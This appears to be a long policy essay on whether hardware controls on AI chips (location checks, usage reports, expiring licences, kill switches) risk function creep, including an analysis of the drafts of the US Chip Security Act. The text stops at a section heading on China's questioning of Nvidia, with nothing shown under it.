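# Function creep in AI chip controls built before they are needed

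## What chip controls are proposed and what function creep means

AI chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, that companies use to train and run large AI models. A chip-level control is a feature in the chip's hardware, firmware (the built-in code that starts and runs it) or software that lets someone other than the user check, limit or stop the chip's use. Researchers and legislators, most of them American, have proposed these controls to catch smugglers and, in a crisis, to slow AI development. Critics fear function creep, the gradual extension of a law, system or technology to purposes other than the one that justified it. A government that installs a control to find smuggled chips might later use it to put pressure on a trading partner, and a chip company might use the same control to hold on to its customers.

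### Why chips, and why before a crisis

Unlike an algorithm or a trained model, a chip can't be copied as a file, and very few firms can make one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, trace the supply chain to Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication, and ASML and a few others for manufacturing equipment. In 2023 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them could leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

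This concentration also gives one government power far beyond its borders. When Jai Vipra wrote *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), every one of the most advanced AI chips relied on American technology at some stage of production. Vipra, a technology researcher at the law school FGV Direito Rio, concluded that Washington could impose controls on the whole world by making them a condition of export. But *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, meaning a product that many depend on and few control, so that cutting access gives leverage. It argues that developers are learning to do more with weaker chips and that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

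*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues for chip controls as insurance. Even if governments see no need to restrain AI today, they may want to later, and by then they may have lost the means. Chips could spread too widely to be recovered. A company could also train a dangerous model, and other countries would struggle to confirm that every copy had been deleted, since the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett's proposed regime would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, where hardware mechanisms would check that nobody was running a prohibited training job. Barnett considers the cost of keeping this option open relatively small today.

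Chip controls would also take years to deploy, so a government that waited for an emergency would have to face it with the chips it already had. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early and detailed case for the controls in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of engineering to secure them properly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds four years for enough of the new chips to spread. On those figures, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Meanwhile, factories keep shipping chips without the features, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concedes that these will go on working outside any such regime during a long transition. It argues that controls need only cover new chips entering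 the market, since the uncontrolled share would then shrink over time.

Calling chip controls "insurance" makes them sound slightly more limited than they are. An insurance policy pays only for the events it names, whereas a chip control can do whatever its design allows once someone switches it on. Supporters want this flexibility. O'Gara and colleagues write that researchers cannot anticipate every future policy use, so they value mechanisms that leave governments room to adapt. Most of the disagreement about function creep in AI chips stems from the fact that a control flexible enough to meet unforeseen dangers can also be used for purposes nobody has yet admitted to.

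### Four kinds of control

The proposals differ greatly in how much power they hand over, and it helps to take them from the weakest to the strongest.

A **location check** shows whoever runs it roughly where a chip is, but stops nothing by itself. Its immediate use is against smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and that existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably receive it as a firmware update. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks. Nvidia has privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they are feasible, according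 to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

A **usage report** shows what a chip has been doing. The chip measures its own work and signs the measurements with a secret key stored inside it, so an outsider can confirm they came from that chip. A simple report would give hours of activity or the number of operations. More ambitious ones would distinguish AI training from other work, or confirm that a developer had kept a forbidden dataset out of a training run, without exposing the model. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations and data transfers, though Ansari warns that engineers built them for debugging and that a determined user could interfere with them. Whoever receives the reports learns a good deal about a company's business, including how much it is training and when, but can stop the work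 only by going to court or to a regulator.

A chip with an **expiring licence** stops working unless somebody renews the licence, whereas a chip under a location check or a usage report keeps working unless somebody intervenes. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence is a signed digital key that unlocks a set amount of computation. It contains one chip's identity number, so the owner cannot use it on another chip, and a serial number that must go up each time, so the owner cannot use it twice. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows. One design from the RAND Corporation would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand is a milder commercial example, which makes customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already have.

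How often a chip's licence must be renewed matters as much as the renewal requirement itself. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading many small security blocks across a chip, each of which would halt part of the circuitry when its allowance ran out. One of its calculations assumes two licences per block per day. On that schedule, if the supplier stopped issuing licences, a data centre would have roughly half a day before its chips began to shut down. The holder of the signing key could also make each renewal conditional on an inspection, a fee or a change of policy.

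**Remote disablement** means stopping or degrading a product from afar, and a "kill switch" is a feature built for this. It can work by refusing to renew a chosen customer's licence, or by shutting off any chip that cannot show it is in a permitted area. In some designs, a chip that detects tampering would blow microscopic fuses inside itself and stop working permanently. Ansari rates the embedded off-switch as still needing research, but thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would create a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would find unacceptable. There are proposals to divide the authority among several countries, but nobody has worked them out in detail.

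The insurance argument is strongest for the licence and the off-switch, because they take years to build, and weakest for the location check, which a manufacturer could add fairly quickly if needed. Yet of the four, the location check is closest to becoming law, mainly because of smuggling today rather than concern about a future AI emergency.

The four controls overlap. A location check needs a secret key in the chip, a way to answer an outside server, and firmware that the user cannot replace without being detected. An operating licence needs much the same. IAPS lists "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify, among the actions regulators could take once they have location data. CNAS suggests that a firmware update could put an early form of operating licence on exported chips in the short term. A promise that a chip will only ever report its location therefore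 depends partly on what firmware its maker sends it later.

### What a ping can establish

Ping-based location verification times a signed reply to establish the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server. The server, called a landmark because its operators know its exact location, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs its answer with its secret key and returns it. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

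A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and nothing the user does to the fibre will make it go faster. If T is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × T / 2.

A reply that comes back after 10 milliseconds has spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip lies within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It could be anywhere in that circle, even next door to the server, because a slow connection also adds delay.

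In an IAPS example based on real network timings, a signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka one way. The chip must therefore be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. If a buyer resells the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka, an area that includes much of China and all of Japan. A regulator can then conclude only that the owner has failed to show the chip is somewhere other than Shanghai.

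A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is hardly evidence that it is far away, because internet traffic seldom takes the most direct route. IAPS traces a packet that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. Round trips from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that, for enforcement, regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country unless its replies rule that out. That may be sensible if the consequence is a phone call or an inspection, but if it is automatic shutdown, a customer with a poor connection would lose use of the chip just as a smuggler would.

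Owners could also cheat by sending the signal over a radio or laser link, which could be faster than fibre and make a distant chip look close. Verifiers could guard against this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so that the 10-millisecond reply allows 1,500 kilometres instead of 1,000. But IAPS found in some experiments that this stricter test might fail to clear more than half of the chips that were where they should be. A more basic weakness is that the ping locates the secret key, which may not be on the chip. If an owner extracts the key and loads it onto another device, that device can reply from Tokyo in place of a chip in Shanghai.

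Even a perfectly accurate location reading would leave out most of what a security agency wants to know. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose findings Tavenner presents, also says the ping has serious limitations, but judged it the most cost-effective method of those it reviewed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the ping did.

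A ping that places a chip only within a circle a thousand kilometres across is no great threat to anyone's privacy. That could change if pings had to be more precise, or if a failed check triggered action automatically. IAPS would also like regulators to be able to spot large clusters of chips, as a sign that someone is training a big model, and this needs more precision. IAPS notes that it becomes impractical if readings are off by more than several kilometres. IAPS leaves open what oversight would keep location schemes from encroaching on civil liberties.

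### What counts as function creep

Writers on surveillance and technology law had used the term "function creep" for years without defining it precisely. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so function creep requires an accepted purpose to depart from. The change must be transformative, meaning a difference in kind. It must also be imperceptible, in the sense that a large step passes for a small one.

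The last condition separates function creep from innovation. People regularly find new uses for old systems, and these are often welcome. Koops explains that the problem with function creep is partly the new use and partly the failure to acknowledge that it is new and needs discussion. Calling something function creep is therefore a demand for a debate that has not taken place, and it leaves the outcome of that debate open.

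Taken strictly, this definition would exclude a new purpose that a legislature adopts openly after a long debate. That seems too narrow for chip controls, because a customer whose chips stop working over a tariff dispute will not care much whether the decision was made quietly or publicly. The broader definition, any gradual extension to purposes other than the one that justified the system, covers both, and Koops's question of whether anyone admitted to the change becomes one thing to check in each case.

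In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is how these systems normally operate. Treating it as an aberration, Kornweitz argues, gives a false impression of control. Kornweitz also doubts purpose limitation, the rule that a system or its data may be used only for stated purposes, because police and intelligence agencies can often override it in the name of national security. This is a problem for chip controls, which are justified on national security grounds from the start.

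Kornweitz gives the example of the United Nations World Food Programme, which announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that their own government would take them for informants. The programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data, but the workers were still in danger because a new use had become conceivable. A chip with an off-switch could likewise drive buyers away even if no one ever used the switch, though the essay does not pursue this parallel.

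Three developments are easy to confuse here, and they call for different remedies.

- **Authorised extension** is a new use adopted by those who lawfully control a system. Suppose a government requires location checks to stop smuggling, and later uses the readings to decide which countries deserve better trade terms. This is function creep proper.
- **Hijacking** is use of a system by people with no authority over it, whether outsiders or insiders. A criminal who steals the signing key for chip licences and holds data centres to ransom is a serious danger, but has not changed the system's purpose.
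- **Loophole closing** widens a rule's reach while keeping its original purpose. If smugglers switch to a chip model that the rule does not cover, and the government adds that model, it is still fighting smuggling.

Better security helps prevent hijacking but does not prevent authorised extension, because the official who adopts the new use holds the genuine key. Closing loopholes is harder to distinguish from function creep. Each addition to a list of chips or countries can be a fair response to evasion, but after twenty additions the rule may cover a large part of the world's computing. It then matters a great deal whether the reasons for the latest addition would have made sense to the people who voted for the first.

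### Vipra's warning and the CNAS case

Vipra makes the fullest argument that chip controls would creep, and intends the objections to hold even if engineers solve the problems of data security and privacy. Vipra's precedent is facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and soon end up using for mass surveillance. Effective chip controls would likewise let governments watch and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including that of ordinary businesses if the state favoured some companies over others. Companies could also profit. Digital locks on films and software have tied customers to particular providers and weakened the idea that buyers own what they have bought, and Vipra expects licences on chips to do the same in an already highly concentrated market.

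Finally, Vipra argues that controls imposed by one country give every other country a reason to develop its own chips. If those countries succeed, the controls no longer restrain the rivals they were aimed at, but governments and companies keep the powers that function creep gave them over everyone still using the controlled hardware.

Vipra's three fears do not apply equally to every control. Surveillance is a real worry with detailed usage reports but a remote one with a ping, and favouritism is possible only with a licence or an off-switch. The comparison with facial recognition is also loose, since police cameras record individuals in the street, while the direct users of AI chips are mostly companies with lawyers. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour developing the mechanisms, nevertheless support Vipra's prediction of commercial lock-in. They mention as an advantage, where Vipra sees a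 harm, that chip companies could use the mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers buy cheap gaming GPUs in bulk and connect them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms, and monitoring would help Nvidia keep the gaming and AI markets separate.

Chip controls look rather attractive in CNAS's comparison with existing restrictions. Export controls, which require government permission to send goods or technology abroad, have to cover many countries and customers to work at all, which costs American firms sales and annoys allies. If a chip could enforce the rules itself, the government could restrict particular users and leave the others alone. CNAS also denies that any of this needs secret monitoring or "back doors". Users would make claims about their own activity that an outsider could check without seeing sensitive data. Licensing would apply where, for instance, the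 owner had obtained a chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check. Much of the technology is already in everyday use, as in the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications.

Limiting the data that leaves a chip is a serious answer to concerns about surveillance, but a weaker one to concerns about favouritism and leverage, because it does not limit the reasons for which someone may refuse to renew the chip's licence. Law or the design of the approval process (some designs would require the consent of several governments) would have to restrict refusals to the two grounds that CNAS mentions. Two passages in which CNAS openly seeks flexibility could also support Vipra's argument. In one, CNAS says that once the features are in the chips, they "need not be used immediately" and would allow quick and flexible responses to new threats. In the other, it imagines the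 government changing export rules through a software update.

By the end of the year, CNAS (2024) was describing chip mechanisms as a broad category with "both desirable and undesirable possibilities". Its example of a desirable one was Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the owner's data and deters theft. That seems right, but control of a well-designed mechanism can pass to someone else, and we can't tell from the design whether it would then be used only for its original purpose. The best available evidence is what happened to older systems that gave governments or companies similar power.

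### How to read the precedents

Those systems range from telephone networks to tractors, and loose comparison would make almost any of them look like a warning. Five questions keep the comparison honest:

1. What purpose did the system's sponsors state at the beginning?
2. Who could change that purpose, and by what procedure?
3. What new uses came, and how soon?
4. Which limits held?
5. How does the case differ from AI chips?

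The second question is usually the most revealing, because a purpose that only a legislature can change is harder to change than one that an official can change with a notice or a manufacturer with an update. The fourth question is included because some limits on a system can hold even as its use creeps beyond others, and the limits that held are worth copying.

The evidence on function creep is also skewed, because the famous cases are famous because the systems' uses expanded. Koops speaks of hundreds of publications every year that use the term to criticise some development in technology or data policy, but hardly anyone writes about a database that kept to its statutory purpose for thirty years. We therefore cannot infer from ten notorious examples whether creep happens to most such systems or to one in a hundred. There is also a smaller error in the other direction, since a system whose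 operators extended it in secret will appear to have kept to its purpose. Estimating how often creep happens would require a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. The well-known cases are better evidence of how a purpose changes and how long that takes.

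## The Chip Security Act and its changing list of purposes

The Chip Security Act is a bill before the United States Congress that would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in forbidden countries. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and by early December 2026 it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Its sponsors rewrote it several times, and the drafts show which uses of chip controls they asked for, gave up or added before any requirement took effect.

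A change between drafts isn't function creep, because the system has no agreed purpose to depart from yet. But the purposes Congress finally enacts will be the baseline for judging later uses. If the list is broad enough, a Secretary of Commerce could use chip controls to win a trade dispute without departing from it, though that would do little to reassure customers abroad.

### The drafts and the bill's progress

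Huizenga's original bill, the *Chip Security Act*, was short and left a great deal to the Secretary of Commerce. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) proposed a replacement. Deleted and inserted words run together in this redline, so a power the drafters struck out can look like one they kept. The clean text of 29 August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), clarifies the most important of the unclear passages, but it was still a discussion draft containing the drafters' queries.

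In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to the bill-tracking page *HR-3447-119*. The longest text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. It would add the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets American military policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members try hard to attach other bills to it.

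Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill, and the House Rules Committee let members offer only amendments on its own list during the debate. The House then passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Progress was slower in the Senate, where Picon (2026), in *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*, described resistance from Democrats protesting against the Iran war. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed its own.

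The chip measures moved separately, through negotiation between party and committee leaders. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that three bills aimed at China, including the Chip Security Act, were about to go into the Senate's NDAA. In November they were still under consideration. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and expected leaders to release the whole package within days. As of 4 December, they had not released it.

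A committee unanimously approved the March text, and the June text is the best guide to what the chief sponsor wanted by the summer of 2026. The negotiators may have agreed on wording that differs from both.

| Provision | May 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that permits location verification, within one year | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, within one year |
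| Broadest aim for later mechanisms | Any national security or foreign policy objective | The same | Gone; United States technology leadership added |
| Study of workload checks and of ways to alter illicit chips | Compulsory | Gone | Gone |
| Later mechanisms that Commerce favours | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | The Act does not require Commerce to impose them | The Act does not direct Commerce to impose them |
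| Who must supply information for the register | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | The same | Anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or shipping the chips |

### How the purposes changed

The May 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It also gave the department a year to study what else the chips should carry, and for what purposes. The first three purposes listed were enforcing export law, preventing unauthorised use and tracing smugglers' intermediaries. The last was "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate.

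That study had to cover two methods that go well beyond checking a chip's location. Workload verification is a kind of usage report that checks what a chip is computing. Methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips would presumably include slowing them down or shutting them off. If the Secretary found a mechanism appropriate, the bill made it compulsory within two years. Smuggling was plainly the sponsors' main concern, but under this wording a Secretary could have ordered workload checks on every exported AI chip to support a tariff negotiation, without asking Congress again.

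By August 2025 the drafters had removed both methods, which were the tools most likely to alarm chip companies. They kept the catch-all purpose, the broadest reason for using whatever tools remained. Commerce no longer had to study workload checks, but it still could, because the bill let it study "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

The June 2026 text no longer includes the catch-all and lists six aims for later improvements. Three concern smuggling and compliance with export law, and two concern running the scheme smoothly and answering industry's complaints. The remaining aim is to ensure "United States technology leadership".

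The June text also mentions technology leadership earlier, as a limit on what Commerce can require. Commerce must first choose, within 210 days, a set of mechanisms that are feasible, cost-effective and consistent with American leadership. A chip company could cite that condition against an expensive requirement. In the later reviews, leadership is one of the aims for which Commerce may strengthen the mechanisms. A Secretary could then defend a new control on the ground that it keeps American companies ahead, whether or not it would help catch smugglers. The drafters probably meant to reassure the industry, but they did not limit the phrase to that meaning.

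The operative clauses had included commercial aims since the previous summer. The drafts of July and August 2025 would have let Commerce issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. One permitted reason was to ensure the "global competitiveness" of American chips. A bill about smuggling would thus have let Commerce pursue trade policy, by restricting a foreign company's chips because buyers preferred them to American ones with tracking.

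The June 2026 text drops that power but keeps a version of the waiver that accompanied it in the July and August drafts. Commerce may suspend the tracking requirements if they place too heavy a burden on American companies and foreign chips without such requirements are plentiful. This is a much milder response to the same problem. But Commerce can use the waiver only when its existing export-control powers, which already include foreign direct product rules, have failed to deal with the foreign chips.

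Dropping the catch-all is an improvement, but the first of the six remaining aims partly replaces it. That aim is better compliance with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export-control statute, which lets the government restrict exports to further its foreign policy as well as to protect national security. If Commerce forbids sales to a country for diplomatic reasons, a mechanism that helps enforce the ban improves compliance with the Act, so the mechanism can still be used for foreign policy under this aim.

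The word "accessed" could also bring back usage reports. Under the June text, Commerce would look for mechanisms that can verify whether somebody has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip. A location check would not reveal, for instance, that a Chinese company was renting time on a chip in Malaysia. To detect illegal access, Commerce would need to know who is using the chip and perhaps for what. Most of the committee would share the purpose of such a report, which is to keep chips out of the wrong hands. It would be hard to say whether the report closed a loophole or was function creep, because Commerce would be pursuing the same smugglers and their customers but also collecting information about every legitimate user.

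### Kill switches and geofencing

Every draft in the table since August 2025, as well as the July redline, mentions kill switches and geofencing, which makes a product stop or slow down outside a permitted area. Under the first item of this passage in the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing. Supporters can fairly cite this as evidence that Congress does not want either.

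This passage, however, only stops anyone from reading the Act as an order to require such mechanisms. It does not provide that the Secretary *may not* require them, as a ban would. A Secretary who chose to require a kill switch could reply that the Act had not directed it and that the decision was the department's own. The drafters had several chances to close this gap, but they wrote "directing" in July 2025, "requiring" in August and "direct" in June 2026, and never "permitting" or "authorising".

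The Secretary might have the power to require a kill switch. The June text lets Commerce require "enhanced" mechanisms later, and it defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to cover almost any security feature in software, firmware or hardware. The best argument against using this power for a kill switch is that the enhancements are supposed to improve mechanisms for verifying where chips have gone, which shutting a chip off doesn't do. A judge might well accept that argument, and might also treat the mention of kill switches as a sign of what Congress intended.

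But a company might struggle to get a judge to hear this argument. The June text applies section 1762 of the 2018 Act to the new scheme. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal rules in court. The sponsors softened this by requiring "robust consultation with the public" at several stages and a proposed rule before the final one. Consultation would at least make it hard to introduce a kill switch quietly.

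The amendment also preserves Commerce's enforcement authority under existing law, so Commerce could try to make an off-switch a condition of an export licence, and the Act would not prevent it. Two smaller edits also leave Commerce more room. The August 2025 draft disclaimed any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the 2026 text disclaims only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it. The earlier draft also disclaimed all hardware-based location checks, while the later one disclaims only those that need physical changes to the hardware. Neither of these narrower disclaimers would prevent Commerce from relying on a secret key already in the chip.

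The exemption for chips inside the United States has the same weak wording, but that matters less here. The main requirement covers only chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so Commerce would have no rule to apply at home even without the exemption. American data centres could still end up with the feature if Nvidia found it simpler to ship the same firmware everywhere, though no federal rule would make them use it.

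The definition of a covered chip sets other, firm limits. It excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as ordinary central processors and most network switches. Commerce must keep revising the definition to maintain these exclusions. A later Secretary who wanted to track gaming cards or laptops under this law would need Congress to amend it.

### What the Secretary could still change

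The June text requires mechanisms that can show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". Such a destination is either a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or "any other country determined by the Secretary". The text sets no criteria for the second group. Commerce could add a country to close a loophole, because smugglers had begun to route chips through it. It could also add one during a dispute over tariffs or digital taxes.

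Adding a country to this list would not by itself forbid sales there, and the diversion still has to be illegal. To cut a country off, Commerce would need a separate export rule, which it can already write under the 2018 Act. The list does, however, allow Commerce to use the tracking system for any export rule it makes. The countries most likely to object would be those through which chips pass legally today, since their data centres would face the extra checks.

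Commerce may also vary the mechanisms "by geographical region and by party", and can take into account national security interests, the risk of diversion and "foreign policy objectives". The sponsors removed that last phrase from the aims for later mechanisms, but it remains in the rule for deciding who gets which mechanism. Variation is sensible because a large American cloud company that runs its own foreign data centres can account for its chips through paperwork, while an unknown reseller in a smuggling hub may need a ping and a visit. A uniform rule would either waste money on checking the cloud company or let the reseller escape scrutiny.

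Commerce could also use this discretion in negotiations, offering a friendly government light paperwork for its companies and threatening an unfriendly one with constant inspections. Under the June text, Commerce would also be asked to recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. As long as the mechanisms only report location, a government that fell out with Washington could face added costs, delays and the loss of future shipments, but it could still use the chips it already had. That would change if Commerce later added an expiring licence or an off-switch, and the June text leaves years to consider it.

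If Congress enacted the June text in December 2026, the final rule would be due by December 2027. Commerce would have to complete its first review of possible enhancements by December 2028 and three more yearly, the last in December 2031. After each review it would have two years to require the enhancements it favoured, so it could still be adding mechanisms in late 2033. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to act within those two years, but the June text only permits it to, so the period now looks more like an expiry date, after which Commerce would need new authority. That would be a valuable limit on function creep, though it seems to be a by-product of softening the bill, and Commerce could argue that its general powers never expire.

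Enhancements receive some scrutiny. Commerce must report to Congress on each review, estimate the costs, consider whether a mechanism would introduce new security weaknesses, and prioritize protecting confidential information. But it does not have to notify Congress before it names a new destination of concern or imposes a stricter mechanism on one region. The waiver has the most demanding procedure in the text. The Secretary must give 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, so suspending the controls would be harder than extending them to another country.

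### The register and a proposed second use

Every draft lets Commerce keep a record of covered chips abroad, with the location and current user of each. Lawmakers changed this provision less than the kill-switch clause, although a complete record would map the world's exported AI computing power. Trade negotiators, sanctions officials and intelligence agencies could all use such a record.

The drafters were not sure what the record should hold. Someone inserted the query "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" in the August 2025 draft, beside the power to demand information for the record. The June 2026 text partly answers this by giving examples of the information that Commerce may demand. It also extends the duty to supply that information from licence holders to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. It sets no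 limit on how long Commerce may keep the information.

Commerce may create the register only "in carrying out" the chip security provisions, which implies a purpose, but nothing expressly limits officials to that purpose once they have the data. The June text also applies the 2018 Act's confidentiality rules, which restrict disclosure to the public. These rules would keep competitors from reading a company's inventory, but they would do little to prevent a second use inside the government.

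Rehman (2026) already advocates one such use, arguing in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the register should be compulsory because the records could be "super useful for treaty verification later". Rehman wants an international treaty to pause AI development, which would need some account of where the chips are. Rehman disclaims legal expertise and deep research in this short blog post, so it tells us little about the plans of Congress or Commerce. But it shows how early a second use can attract supporters, since Rehman made the proposal in November 2026, when the register had no legal basis and no entries.

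The proposal is also open about its purposes, so it lacks the concealment in Koops's definition of function creep. If Congress debated treaty verification and wrote it into the Act, a foreign buyer would know about both purposes before ordering a chip. Trouble would be more likely if Commerce built the register against smuggling and a later administration used it for a treaty that the buyer's government had never joined. Barnett's case for chip controls as insurance depends on governments being able to locate most of the chips, and people who accept that case will see the register as an easy first step. They may be right about its value, and that value would put pressure on a promise to use the register only against smugglers.

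It would also be a weak tool for a treaty. It would leave out chips in the United States, which any treaty partner would want to count, and chips that smugglers had already hidden. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. For more precise locations, officials would have to rely on what companies told them or send inspectors.

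### The case for the bill and the industry's objections

The sponsors' best argument is that tracking could replace cruder restrictions. According to the findings at the start of the May 2025 bill, better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. Most buyers would prefer a location check to being refused a sale because the government cannot tell where the chips will go. But the bill only calls for Commerce to recommend looser rules, so a foreign government could accept the tracking and never receive the larger shipments.

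Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. CSET judged pings the most cost-effective method it reviewed, which is also fairly strong support for the narrow version of the bill. That judgement does not support workload checks or off-switches, which would need separate evidence.

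Commerce might not choose pings, because the bill also counts inspections and regular statements from a trusted company as chip security mechanisms, and Commerce may accept others. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections would give owners time to move anything incriminating before the inspectors arrived, and wants random visits like those in nuclear inspections. Rehman also points out that the original 180-day deadline has become a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. Someone who expects dangerous AI within that time would see the bill's caution as its main fault.

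The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm the account.

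Foster's account, together with the rest of the evidence, makes the "infeasible" claim look weak, but the "untested" claim still has some merit. The March text would have required companies to tell Commerce whenever a mechanism *failed to confirm* that a chip was in order. Slow internet connections cause many such failures, so many of the reports could have been about honest customers. The June text makes this reporting rule optional and, like the March text, allows a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Both provisions should reassure anyone worried about automatic penalties.

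Many of the limits in the bill look like concessions to chip companies. The sponsors disclaimed hardware changes, exempted factories that only fabricate other companies' designs, and made American competitiveness a ground for a waiver. Foreign customers benefit from some of these limits, but only where their interests match those of American suppliers. Their interests diverge on the register and the list of destinations, where the text is loosest. An American chip company may not mind much if Commerce knows where its customers' data centres are, as long as its competitors don't know too.

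The Chinese government sees no security purpose in the three bills. Chow reported that when the plan to put them into the NDAA became public, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "weaponising" economic and technological issues. Beijing has reason to oppose any bill that makes smuggling to China harder, so its complaint is poor evidence about the drafters' intentions. It is better evidence that some foreign buyers will hear from their own government that the controls are an economic weapon, whatever Congress writes.

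Some tracking may begin without the Act. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can track processors for American government audits, according to Faisal, though Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. The Act's clauses on kill switches, confidentiality and data-centre chips concern what Commerce may demand, so they would not govern a condition in Nvidia's own contracts, which Nvidia could change without a vote in Congress.

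## China's questioning of Nvidia over suspected chip controls

In the summer of 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips could report their location and shut down on command. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such switch, and contrasted such switches with software that customers use knowingly and by choice. It later departed partly from that position by requiring foreign neoclouds to run its tracking software. At the time of the dispute, nobody had required a chip-level control on AI chips, so the dispute can show what buyers do when they only expect one.

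### The summons and its grounds

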